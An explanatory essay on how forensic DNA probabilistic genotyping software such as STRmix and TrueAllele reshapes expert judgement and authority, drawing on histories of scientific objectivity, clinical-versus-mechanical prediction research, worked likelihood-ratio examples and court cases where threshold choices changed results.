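# Automation bias and expert authority: what happens to human judgement when algorithms join expert work

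## What makes an expert's judgement count as objective

Courts, hospitals and police forces rely on experts for conclusions that the people acting on them cannot check. Programs now do part of this work. They calculate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Psychologists have studied how experts respond to such output, and when they follow or dismiss it too readily. Sociologists and historians of science have studied the older question of why anyone accepts an expert's conclusion. Both questions come up whenever an expert must defend a result that a program helped to produce.

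A criminal trial is one such occasion. The prosecution calls a DNA analyst, who reports how strongly the DNA on a piece of evidence supports the claim that the defendant contributed to it. The defence lawyer then asks how the witness can present statistics without being a statistician, and how anyone can be an expert in software that someone else developed. Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach (2023) report these challenges in *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?*, from an interview with an analyst at a large urban laboratory whose words gave the article its title. Because the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and nobody can cross-examine a program, the analyst insisted on having made the final decision.

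An analyst who testifies that the conclusion is a personal judgement can be accused of being subjective, and one who credits the software can be asked why an analyst is needed. Both criticisms rest on the assumption that a result is more objective the less any person had to do with it, which scientists have not always believed.

### Three ideals from the scientific atlas

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced that assumption through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists or astronomers learn what to look for. They began with *The Image of Objectivity* (1992). Their book *Objectivity* (2007) distinguishes three ideals that have guided the makers of such images.

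Truth to nature was the ideal of the eighteenth century. Galison (2014) recounts in *Scientific Forms of Sight* that when the anatomist Bernhard Siegfried Albinus drew the human skeleton for his plates of 1747, he corrected whatever was less perfect in the specimen. He wanted to show the human skeleton in general, and any particular one may have a cracked rib. Readers had to trust the person making the corrections, and in that period only a sage or a genius was given that trust.

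By the middle of the nineteenth century there were many more scientists, and their corrected images contradicted one another. Galison (2019), in *Epistemic Virtues*, presents mechanical objectivity as the answer to that worry, an ideal of reaching results by fixed procedure with as little personal judgement as possible. The physiologist Otto Funke, who drew crystals from blood and other body fluids in the 1850s, knew that his microscope put a false yellow tint at the edge of the field, but he drew the yellow anyway. Funke worked by hand, and "mechanical" here refers mainly to the observer's restraint in not correcting what appears, even where a correction would make the picture truer. Daston and Galison treat this restraint as a moral discipline, and they explain the period's admiration for recording machines in the same way, since a machine has no will to hold back. An image can be objective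 in this sense and still be inaccurate, as Funke's were at the edges.

Doctors accumulated accurate pictures of ever more skulls but still could not tell from them whether an odd skull was diseased or merely unusual. For this reason, trained judgement, the ideal of relying on skilled interpretation that can be taught and shared, gained ground in the twentieth century. In a radiographic atlas of the skull from the 1960s, Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer argued that an image showing everything just as it appeared could leave a critical lesion invisible, so the expert had to make it visible. They wanted to show the tumour in one patient's head, whereas Albinus would have wanted to show the perfect skull. The skill did not require genius. According to a well-known atlas of electroencephalograms, which record the brain's electrical activity, people could be taught to distinguish types of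 seizure in a course of several weeks.

None of these ideals replaced the others. When Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi showed images of nerve tissue that he described as less complicated than nature, and Cajal was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat. *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) applies the same distinction to present arguments over algorithms in expert fields. The distinction also fits court testimony well, since analysts appeal to trained judgement when they claim the final decision and to mechanical objectivity when they point to the laboratory's protocol, and many witnesses do both.

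### Why some professions bind themselves with rules

Trained judgement carries weight only with people who believe in the training. The historian Theodore Porter, on whose work Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues draw, wrote about disciplinary objectivity, which people credit to a judgement because the qualified members of a field agree on it. Members of a profession with secure standing can rely on this and need not explain how they reach their conclusions. Porter argued that professions with weaker standing adopt numbers and fixed rules to win trust that their judgement alone does not earn. If he is right, the arrival of rules in a field is much stronger evidence that its members were under pressure than that their judgements were bad.

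Fingerprint examiners in Britain and the United States did the same task under different degrees of scrutiny. Simon Cole's history of the field, which Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues cite, describes how the closely watched British examiners limited their own discretion. They declared a match only if two prints shared at least 16 ridge characteristics, small features such as the point where a ridge ends or divides. American examiners had more autonomy and felt no need for such a rule.

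The contrast between the two countries fits Porter's argument, but two countries are weak evidence for a general law, and the examiners surely differed in more than the scrutiny they faced. The rule also left much to the examiner's judgement, such as whether a smudge was a ridge ending or dirt, and the number 16 was itself someone's choice.

### The case against unaided judgement

The British examiners imposed rules on themselves, but in other fields managers or software developers push for them, citing the experts' costs, error rates and slow turnaround. The sociologist Gil Eyal calls this an objectivity campaign, an effort to replace expert discretion with procedures by presenting that discretion as biased and inconsistent. In *The Crisis of Expertise* (2019), Eyal treats such campaigns as part of a wider problem, in which governments and the public rely on experts more than ever but also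 distrust them more than before. Chesta's review of the book, *What Is Critical About the Crisis of Expertise?* (2021), lists the other remedies Eyal considers, including confining disputes to experts and opening them to lay people. Eyal expects the remedies to backfire because each tends to undermine the others.

A campaign of this kind needs evidence that experts judge badly, and psychologists have supplied a good deal of it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compared forecasts that experts make by weighing facts about a person in their heads with forecasts made by combining the facts in a formula. Their earliest example is a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees that the sociologist Burgess published in 1928. Burgess took 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number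 of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

For the review, Grove searched for English-language studies since the 1920s that compared at least one human prediction about health or behaviour with at least one mechanical prediction. The search produced 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl excluded studies that applied the two methods to different people. They also required that the expert have all the information the formula had, and in most studies the expert had more. They took the median difference between the methods in each study and counted it as a win for one of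 them only if it was large enough to matter, which they set at the equivalent of 60% correct predictions against 50%.

| Outcome by that standard | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Expert clearly more accurate | 8 |

Formal methods equalled or beat experts in 128 of 136 studies, though half of those were ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula, which usually costs less. Training and experience made almost no difference to how well the experts did, and the eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%.

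This is a strong result about one step, combining facts already in hand, and people often supplied those facts. One scale in the review predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It correctly identified 90% of those who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Yet the scale used 30 ratings from social histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them as interpretive as whether a patient had an oral or an anal character. In these studies, somebody also eventually learned the outcome, such as who had broken parole or failed the course. Much expert work lacks that check; a DNA analyst, for example, seldom learns for certain whose cells were on a knife.

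Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, therefore asked instead whether analysts would agree with one another. They obtained the records of a gang rape prosecuted in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, but his testimony was inadmissible under state law without corroboration. The original DNA examiners provided that corroboration by concluding that the men "cannot be excluded" as contributors to a mixture, a sample that holds DNA from more than one person.

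Dror and Hampikian gave 17 working analysts the same charts, the profiles of the victim and three suspects, and the technical details, but told them nothing about the case. The analysts all came from one accredited government laboratory, followed the same guidelines and had nearly nine years' experience on average. On the suspect who mattered most for the study, 12 analysts answered "excluded", 4 "inconclusive" and 1 agreed with the original examiners.

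Analysts gave three different answers from identical data and shared guidelines, which is direct evidence that the conclusion depended on who drew it. The evidence that the plea bargain swayed the original examiners is weaker, because no comparable group of analysts interpreted the sample knowing about the plea bargain, and the comparison covers only one case. Dror and Hampikian concede that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. They also restrict the finding to mixtures, because earlier research suggests that context has the most influence when the data are ambiguous.

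Laboratories can still disagree when they express their conclusions as numbers. Dror and Hampikian describe exercises in which Butler, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sent identical DNA mixture data to volunteer laboratories. For the same profiles, the laboratories reported statistics ranging from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.18 quadrillion.

Advocates of software saw the 17 analysts as support for their case. The legal scholar David Kaye cited them in *Expert Systems and Cognitive Bias*, a set of slides for a US forensic science commission. Kaye concluded that automated systems can work free of irrelevant cues and expectations, but said that somebody should test them on a realistic range of inputs and make sure that they have no biases built in.

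### One virtue among several

Galison replies directly to Grove and Meehl in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, a chapter of *Possible Minds* (2019), edited by John Brockman. He disputes their picture of science as steady progress from impression to procedure. Several fields moved in the opposite direction. From the 1930s, trained observers sorted the spectra of stars more accurately and repeatably than anyone could by following rules. Astronomers who mapped the sun's magnetic field needed a practised eye to separate the signal from instrument artefacts.

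This point about accuracy is weaker now. Astronomers did eventually learn to classify stars by procedure, as Galison acknowledges, and a method that loses to experts in one decade may beat them in a later one. Galison's second argument, made in the same reply and in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (2015), edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, has held up better. He argues that objectivity is one scientific virtue among others and can conflict with accuracy, precision or usefulness in teaching. An early photograph of a dissected body was more objective than an artist's coloured drawing, but medical students could learn far less from it.

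Objectivity can also conflict with openness. After the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the tracks of elementary particles, but they kept its composition a trade secret from the physicists who used it. The film recorded the tracks without anyone's judgement, but the physicists could never be completely confident that they understood the process. Galison sees the same difficulty, with more at stake, when a court relies on proprietary software.

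After Galison's 2019 talk, the computer scientist Danny Hillis objected that people are opaque too. When asked why they decided something, he said, they make up a story, which in many cases has nothing to do with what happened. Galison agreed, and answered only that questioning a person sometimes gets further. How much that matters depends on what someone needs from a judgement. Somebody who wants the highest share of correct answers, and can check them, has good reason to side with Grove and Meehl. A defendant also wants a chance to challenge the reasoning, which a better average does not provide.

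### Work, authority and cognition

Software can change experts' work, authority and cognition separately, but talk of "replacing" experts treats these as a single change. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues expected the DNA programs they studied to redistribute all three. Work here means who does which task, authority means the standing to have one's conclusions accepted and acted on by others, and cognition means how someone reaches a conclusion.

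Suppose an Illinois parole board had adopted Burgess's count of 21 factors. A clerk could have done the counting, leaving the psychiatrists with less work. The board's authority would have depended on whether it could overrule the count and whether anyone would have backed it when a released prisoner offended again. A psychiatrist who saw the score before interviewing the prisoner might also have formed a different opinion, while keeping the same job and the same right to decide. An observer who looked only at the division of tasks would have missed that change in opinion.

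Psychologists have named two ways the change in cognition can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its failure to flag anything, despite other evidence that should have outweighed it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour because the program marked nothing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, as when a parole board rejects a statistical prediction from a system with a better record than its own.

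## How DNA software turns a mixed sample into a number

Judging whether an analyst trusts a program too much requires knowing what the program computes and what the analyst decided before running it. In forensic DNA work, analysts run the software after a series of laboratory steps. This software, called probabilistic genotyping (or probabilistic DNA profiling in some studies), computes how strongly a DNA mixture supports one account of its contributors over another. STRmix and TrueAllele are two commercial programs of this kind.

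### From swab to chart

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the process into measurement and interpretation. Measurement starts when someone swabs a surface, such as the handle of a knife. The laboratory extracts DNA from the cells on the swab and checks how much human DNA there is. A few cells hold too little DNA to detect, so the laboratory then copies selected stretches of it millions of times, a step called amplification.

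Each of these stretches is at a known place on the genome, called a locus, and consists of a short sequence repeated several times. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each variant, or allele, is named by that number. Everyone has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent. If a person has 10 repeats on one copy and 12 on the other, the result is written 10,12. If they inherited allele 10 from both parents, it is written 10,10. Current kits examine about two dozen loci, which together make up a few thousand of the genome's three billion letters.

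An instrument sorts the copies by length and draws a chart of peaks, called an electropherogram. The position of a peak identifies the allele, and its height is roughly proportional to the amount of DNA. A sample with plenty of DNA from one person produces one or two clear peaks at each locus, and different laboratories get the same profile from it.

A touched object may carry only tens of cells, which makes the chart unreliable. Drop-out occurs when an allele in the sample leaves no detectable peak. With so few molecules to copy, chance strongly affects which ones the reaction copies, so a person with alleles 10 and 12 may show only the 10. Drop-in is a stray peak from DNA unrelated to the sample, perhaps a trace on the laboratory's plasticware. Because of such effects, two tests of the same faint sample can produce different charts.

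Even in good samples, the DNA strands sometimes slip during copying. This adds a small peak, called stutter, usually one repeat shorter than the real allele, so a tall peak at 10 often has a small one at 9 beside it. In a mixture, that small peak could also be a real allele from somebody who left very little DNA, and the two often look the same on the chart.

### Why reading by eye stopped working

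The 17 analysts who disagreed about the Georgia mixture were reading charts like these. Yet for years analysts read most samples without much trouble. *Evaluation of forensic DNA mixture evidence* (Bieber, Buckleton and colleagues, 2016) explains that early mixtures came mainly from sexual assaults and similar evidence. They usually held plenty of DNA from two people, and the laboratory could already identify one of them because the sample came from that person's body. The analyst could subtract the victim's alleles and attribute the rest to the other contributor.

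Even a three-person mixture can be manageable if two of the people are known. *A crime case involving a mixture of three individuals* (2025) includes a locus where the mixture showed alleles 13, 14 and 15. One known contributor was a 13,14 and the other a 14,14, so the third person had to be a 13,15, a 14,15 or a 15,15. At the allele frequencies given, about 14% of people have one of those genotypes. This calculation can be done by hand in a few lines, but it assumes that no alleles dropped out. At another locus, the mixture was missing an allele that one of the known contributors had, and the researchers used software.

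These difficulties compound in a faint mixture of three or four people, most of them unknown. Contributors often share common alleles, so counting peaks is a poor way to estimate how many people there were. *Estimating the number of contributors to two-, three-, and four-person mixtures* (2011) reports samples made from three donors in which the number of different alleles was typical of two. The assumed number of people also changes how likely the analyst should think drop-out is. Bieber and colleagues imagine a chart with exactly four alleles at every locus. Two people would account for all of them, with no sign that any are missing, but if there were five people, some of their alleles would almost certainly have dropped out.

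The statistic that most American laboratories used for mixtures, the combined probability of inclusion, could not account for this. It gives the share of the population that an analyst would have to include as possible contributors. It is valid only where every contributor's alleles are visible, so analysts had to leave out any locus where drop-out was possible. Inman, Rudin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Lab Retriever* that these omissions could understate the evidence against a real contributor or wrongly include a non-contributor. According to Butler (2024), *History of DNA Mixture Interpretation*, the move to probabilistic genotyping changed the question analysts asked from whether a genotype was present in the mixture to how strongly the data supported its presence.

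### What the likelihood ratio means

The programs answer the new question with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis:

LR = P(evidence | H1) / P(evidence | H2)

For a three-person mixture, H1 is usually that the suspect and two unknown people contributed DNA, and H2 that three unknown people unrelated to the suspect did. A ratio of 1,000 means the observed peaks are 1,000 times more probable under H1 than under H2. A ratio below 1 favours H2.

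Reading the ratio as the probability that the suspect is guilty, or even that the DNA is the suspect's, is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Butler and colleagues illustrate it with the old example of concluding that a four-legged animal is almost certainly a cow because a cow almost certainly has four legs. To get the probability that the suspect contributed DNA, someone has to supply the odds before the DNA result and multiply them by the ratio. If the suspect was no more likely to be the source than any of 10,000 other people, the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to the suspect and one equally likely person, the same ratio would give odds of 1,000 to 1.

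Even if a person's DNA is on a knife, proving guilt takes more evidence, because DNA can pass from one surface to another, sometimes more than once, and may be there for innocent reasons.

A German expert group recommended that, at a likelihood ratio of 30 billion, an expert may tell the court that there is no reasonable doubt about whose DNA it is. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2025), in *Scientific imperialism*, object that this conclusion also depends on the prior odds and on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that both are for the court to judge. Their objection matters in practice too. Few plausible prior odds would change the conclusion at a ratio that large, but the ratio normally compares the suspect with an unrelated stranger, and it can be far smaller if the real alternative is the suspect's brother.

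### One locus by hand

In a simplified example, a sample comes from one person and shows only allele 10 at a certain locus, where the suspect has alleles 10 and 12. Allele 10 has a frequency of 0.2 in the population, each allele has a chance d of dropping out, and there is no drop-in.

If the suspect is the source, the 10 must have survived and the 12 must have dropped out, which has probability d(1 − d). If an unknown person is the source, there are three possibilities:

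| Genotype of the unknown person | Share of the population | Chance of seeing only a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,10 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 1 − d² |
| 10 and any other allele | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | d(1 − d) |
| No 10 | 0.64 | 0 |

A 10,10 person shows the peak unless both copies drop out, hence 1 − d². Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives the bottom half of the ratio:

LR = d(1 − d) / [0.04(1 − d²) + 0.32d(1 − d)]

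When d is 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3, so the locus slightly favours the suspect's presence. Drop-out is then so common that the missing 12 is only weak evidence against the suspect, and the 10 does match. When d is 0.02, the ratio is about 0.42 and the locus favours an unknown person. The suspect could have produced this chart only if the 12 dropped out, a 1-in-50 chance, whereas a 10,10 person would produce it almost every time. The ratio crosses 1 at a drop-out chance of 1 in 16. At d = 0 the ratio is zero, which matches the older yes-or-no reading that excludes the suspect.

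Now suppose that ten loci all showed this pattern. The calculation treats loci as independent, so it multiplies their ratios. With d at 0.5, the peaks are about 3,700 times more probable if the suspect is the source. With d at 0.02, the same peaks are about 5,400 times more probable if the source is someone else.

However, the two values of d would rarely be equally reasonable for the same real chart. The taller the peak at 10, the more DNA the sample probably contained, and the less likely it is that a 12 was lost. The example leaves out peak heights, so d has to come from another source.

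### How real programs differ

Lab Retriever, the free program that Inman and colleagues built, is fairly close to the example. It considers only which alleles appear, and the user enters a single value of d for all loci and all contributors. Inman and colleagues provide a spreadsheet that estimates d from the average peak height, and they suggest trying a range of values. The program also allows for drop-in, up to four unknown contributors, and distant shared ancestry between the suspect and the real source.

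A smaller difference from the example is that Lab Retriever halves the d² term for a 10,10 person, because both copies of the allele disappear together somewhat less often than d² would imply. At d = 0.5, this change alone lowers the ten-locus result from about 3,700 to about 2,400. Other researchers use d² unchanged. *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis* (2024), for instance, uses 0.01 for one allele and 0.0001 for a matching pair.

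STRmix and TrueAllele also use the heights of the peaks, and programs of this type, called continuous, estimate drop-out from them. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with strict convergence criteria reduces run-to-run variability* (Susik, Schönborn and Sbalzarini, 2022) describes a model based on the one in STRmix. The calculation takes one possible combination of genotypes, one for each contributor, and assumes values for each person's share of the DNA, how far that DNA has degraded and how well each locus copies. From these it predicts the height of every peak, including stutter, and computes how probable the observed heights would be. The probability of drop-out is the chance that a predicted peak falls below the height at which the laboratory starts counting peaks.

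In an example from Susik and colleagues, one contributor has alleles 15 and 16, and the other has a 14 and an allele that dropped out. The peak at 14 then combines the second person's allele with stutter from the first person's 15. Neither person has an 18, so the peak at 18 must be drop-in. Another combination of genotypes would fit the same peaks better or worse. The program weights each combination by its fit and by how probable it is under each hypothesis, adds up the weights for H1 and for H2, and divides the H1 total by the H2 total.

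The shares and the degradation are unknown, and there are too many possible values to try them all. TrueAllele's model has hundreds of variables, according to *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (2014). The programs therefore sample possible solutions, commonly with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a guess and makes random changes, mostly keeping those that fit the peaks better but sometimes accepting a worse fit to avoid getting stuck. The program discards the early steps and gives more weight to combinations that turn up often in the remaining ones.

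Because the changes are random, a second run gives a slightly different answer. Riman, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo*, ran the same files with the same settings at three laboratories and found that the variation came from the random numbers and that the choice of computer made no difference. The variation is usually small. Repeated TrueAllele runs in the Virginia study typically differed by a factor of about 2. *Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* (2017) reports two runs on each of 72 mixtures, and the results for true contributors never differed by more than a factor of 3.4. A factor of 2 hardly matters when the ratio is in the billions, but it could matter when the ratio is 150.

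Susik and colleagues cite larger, tenfold differences between identical STRmix runs, which they blame on lax rules for deciding when a run has gone on long enough. Their own stricter rule cut the variation by about a factor of ten. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, found a much larger gap in one of 154 mixtures from Portuguese police work. STRmix gave a ratio of 3.8 billion for that mixture, then a ratio far below 1 after they changed how it modelled drop-in. When they repeated both calculations three times, the results again differed widely, which suggested that the sampling had not settled and that the change of model was not the main cause. Longer runs can fix this, but an analyst who runs the program once, as is normal in casework, may not notice the problem without checking the program's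 diagnostics.

### What a person still supplies

Random sampling was the smallest source of disagreement when Bright, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, compared results from 174 participants. The larger differences came from what people had put into the program or left out. Bright and colleagues, who include developers of STRmix, agree with Butler and colleagues that no sample has one true likelihood ratio, since every ratio depends on a model and its assumptions. People choose the following, some for each case and some once for a whole laboratory:

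- The peak threshold, meaning the height at which a peak counts as more than noise. If it is too high, real alleles disappear, and if it is too low, noise enters the calculation. One method that Inman and colleagues suggest is to double the tallest noise peak found in samples without DNA.
- The number of contributors. The analyst normally selects it, as Sallavaci (2025) explains in *Algorithms on Trial*, although STRmix can accept a range. Programs routinely handle up to four people, and some can handle five or six.
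- The two hypotheses. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example with two loci in which the ratio is 4,143 if the analyst assumes that the victim contributed. With the same peaks, it is 8 if the alternative source is the suspect's untested brother.
- The population data, which set how common each allele is, and the allowance for shared ancestry. In the same textbook example, raising that allowance from zero to 1% lowers the ratio from 2,895 to 1,144.
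- The run settings, such as how many solutions to sample. The laboratory in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* tried between 40,000 and 400,000 steps, with more for mixtures of more people.
- The figure to be reported. Lab Retriever gives a separate ratio for each population group, and STRmix can give a lower bound that allows for sampling variation, a method that Bright, Lee and colleagues (2021) re-examined in *Revisiting the STRmix™ likelihood ratio probability interval coverage considering multiple factors* after it had fallen short of its intended 99% coverage. Laboratories may also add words to the number. On one American scale, a ratio of 9,000 is "moderate support" and one of 11,000 is "strong support".

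## Where human choices go when software does the calculating

A jury that hears a likelihood ratio usually learns little about the threshold, hypotheses and settings behind it. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues, following Eyal, argue that software generally backgrounds expert judgement in this way rather than removing it. A backgrounded judgement is a human choice that still shapes the result but has moved out of sight into code, convention or interpretation.

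Laboratories usually adopt such software in the hope of relying less on personal judgement. SWGDAM, the working group that writes guidelines for American DNA laboratories, describes probabilistic genotyping as a way to reduce subjectivity, not to replace human interpretation. The legal scholar Roth (2016) was less confident, warning in *Trial by Machine* of "hidden subjectivities and errors" in the machines that criminal courts rely on. Roth also noted that the state selectively promotes the objectivity of DNA software, which typically makes a match look more incriminating, while praising the personal judgement of fingerprint examiners, whose claims such software might weaken.

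Some human choices are hidden in source code. A defence lawyer told Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues about a change to one program's code that raised a likelihood ratio by 10 to 15 orders of magnitude, or at least ten-billion-fold. The company insisted that this was a modelling decision and not a bug, and the lawyer wondered why the company was then discarding it. This account relies on one lawyer's memory, but STRmix's developers have also described in print how results can depend on modelling choices. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (Buckleton, Susik and colleagues, 2023) traces the disagreement between STRmix and its open-source rival to how each program estimates its unknown quantities. Programmers make such choices deliberately, whereas FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner built and later retired, dropped loci from its calculation because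 of an error, without the analyst's knowledge.

People stop recognising other choices as choices because everyone in a laboratory makes them the same way. The same lawyer described a laboratory that runs each sample under one set of assumptions and reports one ratio in court. When a defence expert disagreed about the number of contributors, the laboratory refused to rerun the analysis, although it accepts that nobody can know the number for certain.

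Analysts also make choices while interpreting the output and then credit the result to the program. One analyst could see that a two-person mixture came mostly from one person, but STRmix failed to find this major contributor. Laboratory protocol did not let the analyst separate the mixture by hand, so the analyst changed the starting proportions from 50-50 to 90-10, which let the program proceed. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues call such adjustments repair. If 90-10 was only a starting point, a long enough run from 50-50 should have reached the same answer, so the change may only have saved time, but the analyst had already decided what the answer should look like. Another analyst explained that colleagues do not take offence at a correction "because STRmix said it".

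### Two programs and a plastic bag

It is hard to see in ordinary casework how much the programs depend on such choices, because a laboratory normally uses one program once. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal drug case in which two programs analysed DNA from the same plastic bag, which had held drugs. The DNA was a faint mixture, apparently from two people. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. TrueAllele gave a ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million for the same hypothesis, depending on the reference population.

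Both programs' results favoured the defendant, but they could still have led a court to opposite conclusions. If other evidence had already put the odds at 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the bag, STRmix's result would have lowered them to about 4 to 1. TrueAllele's lowest figure would have reversed them, to about 12,000 to 1 that the DNA was not there.

Thompson, who advised the prosecution, compared the two analyses locus by locus and found several reasons their results differed. The programs used different peak thresholds, so they worked from different peaks. They also modelled the peaks differently and made different estimates of how much of the DNA came from each person. At some loci, TrueAllele assigned ratios by a procedure that Thompson considered ad hoc. He concluded that such analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and called for tests on samples of known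 origin that closely resemble the evidence.

No court ruled on the discrepancy. The prosecution had asked for a hearing to keep the DNA evidence out, which is unusual because the defence normally challenges these programs. The prosecutor then dropped the more serious possession charge, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

### The developers' replies

In a commentary on Thompson's report, TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, and two co-authors blamed the gap on the amount of data each program used (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2023). The laboratory had set STRmix's threshold for peak height at 40 relative fluorescence units, which left it with 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele, which does not need such a threshold, used 210 peaks at 21 loci. Perlin and colleagues then ran STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 units, and at 10 units its result came close to TrueAllele's.

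Members of the STRmix group published their own reply, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). They too reran their program, at 25 units, and found that the programs' results moved closer together. They also tried assuming a third contributor, although they saw no sign of one in the data. The table combines the published results, giving each as the strength of support for the defendant not having contributed.

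| Peak threshold | Assumed contributors | STRmix ratio against contribution | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 units | 2 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| 40 units | 2 | 24 | Original casework |
| 25 units | 2 | about 125,000 | STRmix group |
| 20 units | 2 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 units | 2 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 25 units | 3 | about 20 | STRmix group |
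| 10 units | 3 | 4 | STRmix group |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the two teams may have used different settings and the casework figure is a bound, not a best estimate. Even so, the range is enormous for one program and one sample. Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data yielded more information, but their own results only roughly support this. The run at 10 units used 54 peaks but gave a weaker ratio than the run at 20 units, which used 38. Some of the extra peaks may have been noise or may have fitted the defendant by chance.

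The replies do answer one of Thompson's concerns, that a wide difference suggests one or both programs may be untrustworthy. Different inputs should produce different outputs, and a program that returned 24 whatever peaks it received would be useless. The STRmix group use an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger, in which two weather forecasts that disagree show only that forecasts can differ. Deciding which to believe requires each forecaster's record over many days.

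The plastic bag also seems to have been an extreme case. Orozco (2023), in *TrueAllele and STRmix*, ran 36 known mixtures of DNA from two to five people through both programs and found no statistically significant difference overall, though some individual results diverged. According to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, STRmix and EuroForMix results for mixtures are generally within a factor of ten of each other.

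The replies do, though, confirm Thompson's finding about human choice. Both teams explain the gap by a threshold that someone had set. The STRmix group object that this was not the analyst's decision, because the laboratory had fixed the threshold much earlier, when it validated its instrument. They are right about the procedure, but this is what Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues mean by backgrounding. Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues also claim that a backgrounded choice is hard to defend once someone asks about it. The STRmix group's account helps to explain why, since the witness under cross-examination is often not the person who made the choice.

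TrueAllele uses no threshold, but it still depends on human judgement, because programmers had to decide how its model would estimate the amount of baseline noise in each peak. A laboratory that switches from STRmix to TrueAllele therefore moves a judgement about faint peaks from its own manual to the vendor's code.

The exchange also revealed a little-noticed choice, to report STRmix's lower bound. This bound is cautious when the ratio is above 1, because it understates the case against the suspect, but when the ratio is below 1 it exaggerates the evidence that the suspect did *not* contribute. Thompson pointed out that the analyst had reported the lower bound in this case. The STRmix group replied that the software gave users no upper bound and that they knew of no guidance on which to report. The lower bound protects defendants in most cases, but here it moved the result further in the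 defendant's favour, apparently without anyone having decided that it should.

### Fifty units or thirty

The threshold used for the bag affected how strongly the evidence favoured a defendant. In an earlier murder case in New York, the two companies disagreed about whether a threshold had turned evidence in a defendant's favour into evidence against him.

In October 2011 someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam. Police collected dozens of DNA samples from the apartment. The state laboratory excluded Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother, from every sample that allowed a comparison except scrapings from the boy's fingernails. The scrapings contained about a hundred times as much of the boy's DNA as anyone else's. TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, according to the court. The prosecution later turned to John Buckleton, one of STRmix's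 developers, who reported a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed.

Buckleton had used a threshold of 50 units. Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, presents this as a biased selection of data in *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016). It quotes an exhibit that Perlin prepared for the defence, which argues that peaks between 30 and 50 units could have helped Hillary and that STRmix, which had also been validated at 30, would have excluded him at that level. But STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* says that 50 units was the State Police laboratory's own validated threshold, and that at this level 11 alleles across three tests of the sample matched Hillary's, with none left unexplained.

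In *Decision and Order*, Judge Felix Catena (2016) ruled the STRmix result inadmissible without mentioning either threshold. He accepted that scientists generally regard the program as reliable, but excluded the result because the State Police laboratory had never tested STRmix on its own samples. Nobody had therefore established the six settings that the program needs for each laboratory. Buckleton testified to taking values from other reliable sources and relying on "the forgiveness of the system" for any inaccuracies. One of these values was a drop-in rate of zero, and Catena noted that any higher rate would have helped Hillary. When the prosecution asked him to reconsider, Catena refused in a second *Decision and Order* (2016), again because the laboratory had not validated the program.

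The evidence that 30 units would have excluded Hillary therefore comes from a competitor of STRmix, and the defence of 50 units comes from STRmix itself, so neither source is neutral. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) reports that changing the threshold altered STRmix's results a million-fold in both the Hillary case and the drug case, and recommends that laboratories test a range of thresholds or use TrueAllele. The drug case makes a large effect plausible, since STRmix's own developers found one there, but it cannot show which threshold was right for the fingernail scrapings.

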